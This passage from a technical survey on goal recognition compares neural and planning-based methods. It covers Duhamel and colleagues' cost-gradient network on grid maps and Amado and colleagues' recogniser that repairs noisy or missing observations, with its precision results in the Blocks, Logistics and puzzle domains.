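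In both systems described so far, the network and the symbolic method run separately and are combined only at the end. The causal-link labels of Serina and colleagues add planning knowledge earlier, during training. Duhamel and colleagues go further and include plan costs in the network's input, both in training and in use.

Their input is the change in remaining cost at every step:

c(s_{t−1}, g) − c(s_t, g)

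Here s_t is the agent's position after step t, g is a candidate goal and c is the lowest cost of any path between them. A positive number means the step brought the agent closer to g. Duhamel and colleagues call the full table of these numbers the gradients of costs.

The wandering agent on the open grid shows what the extra detail adds. It moves two cells right, one up and four left, and the candidate destinations are at the upper left and upper right:

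| Step | Right | Right | Up | Left | Left | Left | Left | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left destination | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Right destination | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The sums are the values of Δ from Masters and Sardina's shortcut with the sign reversed, so a network could reproduce the shortcut by adding up each row. But it can also learn to give later steps more weight, and the last four steps here all point to the left destination. The network can learn from examples how much to discount the early steps, which depends on how erratic the agents are. In cost-based formulas, someone has to choose β to account for erratic behavior, and β can't weight one step differently from another.

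For the grid tests, Duhamel and colleagues used 30 StarCraft maps with five random goals each. The network received a sequence of images, each with nine channels for obstacles, free cells, the agent's position, each of the five goals and the cost changes. Because every goal has its own channel, the network can work on new maps. Three convolutional layers processed each image, a recurrent layer combined the results over time, and two dense layers produced a probability for each goal. A simple search computed all the path costs in advance.

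This network was more accurate than the shortcut on new arrangements of 16 by 16 cells. It did poorly on 64 by 64 grids, and the researchers didn't have enough computing power to train it on 128 by 128. Training had already used about 820,000 generated paths for the small grids and four million for the medium ones.

The straight-line version, an LSTM that received only changes in straight-line distance, beat the shortcut on the largest grids. This doesn't show that approximate distances are better inputs than exact costs, because that network was also much smaller and received no images. The earlier test on pedestrians fed both kinds of input to the same small LSTM, and both worked. The obvious next experiment is to give that LSTM exact cost changes on large grids.

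Duhamel and colleagues also corrupted the map's costs. In one test, each move had a 20% chance of receiving a random extra cost between 0 and 10. In another, every move received an extra cost in that range, which raised the average cost of a normal move from 1 to 6. Both networks handled the corruption better than the shortcut did. This was inevitable for the straight-line version, because it doesn't use the map's costs. The other network still received the true walls through its remaining channels, and it may have learned during training how much weight to give the costs. Testing a version without the cost channel would show how much the costs contributed.

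All these tests use navigation problems in which every step from the start is visible. In the blocks domain, each recognition problem would require computing as many plan costs as goal mirroring does, and training would require computing them for thousands of plans. Missing actions would also be a problem, because the planner needs the agent's state at each step.

Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues also start from the problem that people behave less rationally than planning methods assume. In *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023), they add a classifier trained on observed behaviour to a planning-based recogniser.

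### Repairing the observations first

The methods above take the record as accurate. A false action can make the exact test in the Fast and Slow system reject the true goal, and the planner's wrong answer then replaces the network's. Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi, in *Robust Neuro-Symbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* (2023), instead try to reconstruct what the agent really did. Their recogniser observes states and does the following for each candidate goal:

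1. Start from the initial state and look at the next observed state.
2. If a single action leads there, accept it and move on.
3. If not, assume that something is missing. Use the domain model to list every state that one action can reach, add the most likely one to the sequence and try again.
4. If an observation seems unreachable but a later one can be reached without it, treat it as false and skip it.
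5. Treat the goal as the last observation, and stop when the sequence reaches it or when too many guesses in a row have failed.

The recogniser then picks the goal whose sequence includes the most observations. If there is a tie, it takes the shortest sequence.

Suppose all four blocks start on the table and the first observation shows B on A. No single action leads from the first state to the second. The agent could have picked up any of the four blocks, but only picking up B puts the observed state one action away, so the recogniser fills in "the hand holds B". The sequence for goal 1 (B on A and D on C) then has four actions in all. Goal 2 needs six, because the agent would have to take B off A again, so the recogniser picks goal 1.

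Step 3 has three versions. The network version uses an LSTM to predict the next state and picks the reachable state most similar to the prediction. The heuristic version, which has no learned part, estimates the distance from each reachable state to the next observation and to the goal, and picks the state with the lowest average. The combined version removes the reachable states that differ too much from the LSTM's prediction, then applies the heuristic to the rest.

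The cut-off for removing states is the average of the network's accuracy on whole states and its accuracy on single facts, which is 0.82 in Blocks and 0.92 in Logistics. As written, this seems backwards, because a higher cut-off removes fewer states and so gives a more accurate network less influence.

### How the repairs cope with noise

Amado and colleagues ran their tests on small versions of Blocks and Logistics and on two puzzles whose domain models a program had learned from pictures: the 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, and Lights-Out, where pressing a light also switches its neighbours. The LSTM trained on 80 plans per domain, cut into many shorter pieces. The 20 test plans, each used at five levels of observability from 10% to 100%, gave 100 problems with six candidate goals each.

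The researchers added noise by giving each observation a 10% or 20% chance of being replaced with a false one. The table gives precision in percent without noise, then with 10% and 20% noise.

| Domain | Network version | Heuristic version | Combined version | Exact planning (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 92, 85, 84 | 80, 64, 63 | 95, 92, 91 | 40, 11, 7 |
| Logistics | 72, 72, 73 | 84, 84, 82 | 82, 81, 80 | 44, 53, 40 |
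| Lights-Out | 86, 79, 86 | 56, 67, 58 | 93, 84, 87 | 20, 20, 20 |
| 8-puzzle | 85, 86, 78 | 74, 67, 70 | 97, 96, 94 | 18, 18, 18 |

Averaged over the domains, the combined version drops from 92% to 88% when a fifth of the observations are false. It also has the highest average precision at every level of observability. Learning helps most in Blocks and the two puzzles. In Logistics, the heuristic alone does slightly better, probably because packages can travel in almost any order and the LSTM can't predict which comes next. The network version, too, relies on the domain model to list the reachable states, so it isn't a purely learned recogniser.

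The exact planner's scores make it look worse than it is, because precision here is accuracy divided by spread, the average number of goals returned. In the two puzzles, the planner returned about five of the six goals because the learned models were poor. Even in Blocks it returned 2.1 goals on average, so a precision of 40% means that the true goal was among them about 84% of the time. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which ranks the goals, is a better baseline. It reached 73% in Blocks without noise, and the combined version still beats it by 22 points.

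For noisy observations, the only outside baseline is the exact test, which was bound to fail because it has to include every false observation. The comparison leaves out landmark scoring and the linear program that can ignore some observations, both of which handle noise much better. Amado and colleagues also tried Sohrabi and colleagues' method, which allows for false observations, but it ran out of time or memory.

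With twenty test plans per domain, chance can also affect the results a lot. The exact planner's precision in Logistics rises from 44% to 53% when 10% of the observations become false, and the heuristic version gains 11 points in Lights-Out. Noise shouldn't help, so differences of this size between methods may also be due to chance. At low observability, many records contain no false observations, since a record with two observations has a 64% chance of containing none at 20% noise.

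Noise harms the reconstructed plan more than the inferred goal. In Blocks, 20% noise lowers the combined version's precision by only four points, but it lowers the share of correct answers that came with an optimal plan from 97% to 68%. Someone who needs only the goal can therefore tolerate more sensor errors than someone who wants to know what the agent did.

The method is fairly fast, at 0.7 seconds per problem in Blocks and 7 to 17 seconds in the other domains without noise. But Chiari and colleagues decided against using it as their fast solver because its test problems were much simpler than theirs. Its Logistics domain has 48 facts, while theirs has 154.

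### Newer work on noise and rules

A false observation rate of 20% is realistic for cameras. In *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026), the network that turns recordings into action labels is right 82% of the time. The system infers a person's overall intention from these labels, using logical rules in place of a planner. Penalizing rule violations during training removes 60% to 71% of the predictions that the rules make unreachable, and hard masks can block forbidden outputs. On synthetic episodes with correct action labels, the system identified the intention 77.5% of the time halfway through the episode and 81.4% of the time three quarters of the way through.

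Wen and Amado (2025) handle noise without a domain model. Their recogniser learns causal relations from data and then compares how likely the observed path is under each goal. They report nearly the same performance with noise as without it. Recent tests of language models don't yet add evidence about noise, because Gusmão and colleagues excluded false observations.

### Finding out what is missing

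If the planner may be running out of time, raising its time limit on a sample of problems can show which combination is worth building. In Zenotravel, raising the limit from five minutes to 30 increased the planner's accuracy by 11 points, so it makes sense to use the network first and run the planner only on doubtful cases. In Logistics, the same change added only five points and left the planner less accurate than the network, so a faster symbolic method, such as landmark scoring, is better to combine with the network there.

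The Fast and Slow system averaged six minutes per problem in Depots, but that average can mislead anyone with a deadline. About two thirds of the problems needed only the network, and the rest averaged 19 minutes. A robot that has to act within seconds should use LGRNet, or take the network's answer and let the planner correct it later.

Training the network on progressively larger sets of plans shows whether more data would help. In Depots with half the plan visible, accuracy rose from 61% with 12,000 plans to 75% with 18,000 and 77% with 24,000, so more plans would probably add little. In Zenotravel, accuracy stopped improving by 6,000 plans. Correcting the remaining errors in both domains requires other information, such as the initial state or the planner's costs. When only a few dozen plans exist, the approach of Amado and colleagues looks more promising than GRNet because the domain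 model limits the LSTM's choices to states that one action can reach, though the evidence for this comes only from small domains.

If the exact test finishes for every candidate goal and rejects them all, the record contains errors, the domain model is wrong, the agent isn't following an optimal plan, or its goal isn't on the list. More planning time won't fix any of these problems, but comparing a few records with what the agent did can show which one is present. If some observations are false, the system needs a method that can skip them. If the costs are wrong or the agent is erratic, it needs a network that learns how much weight to give the planner's output.
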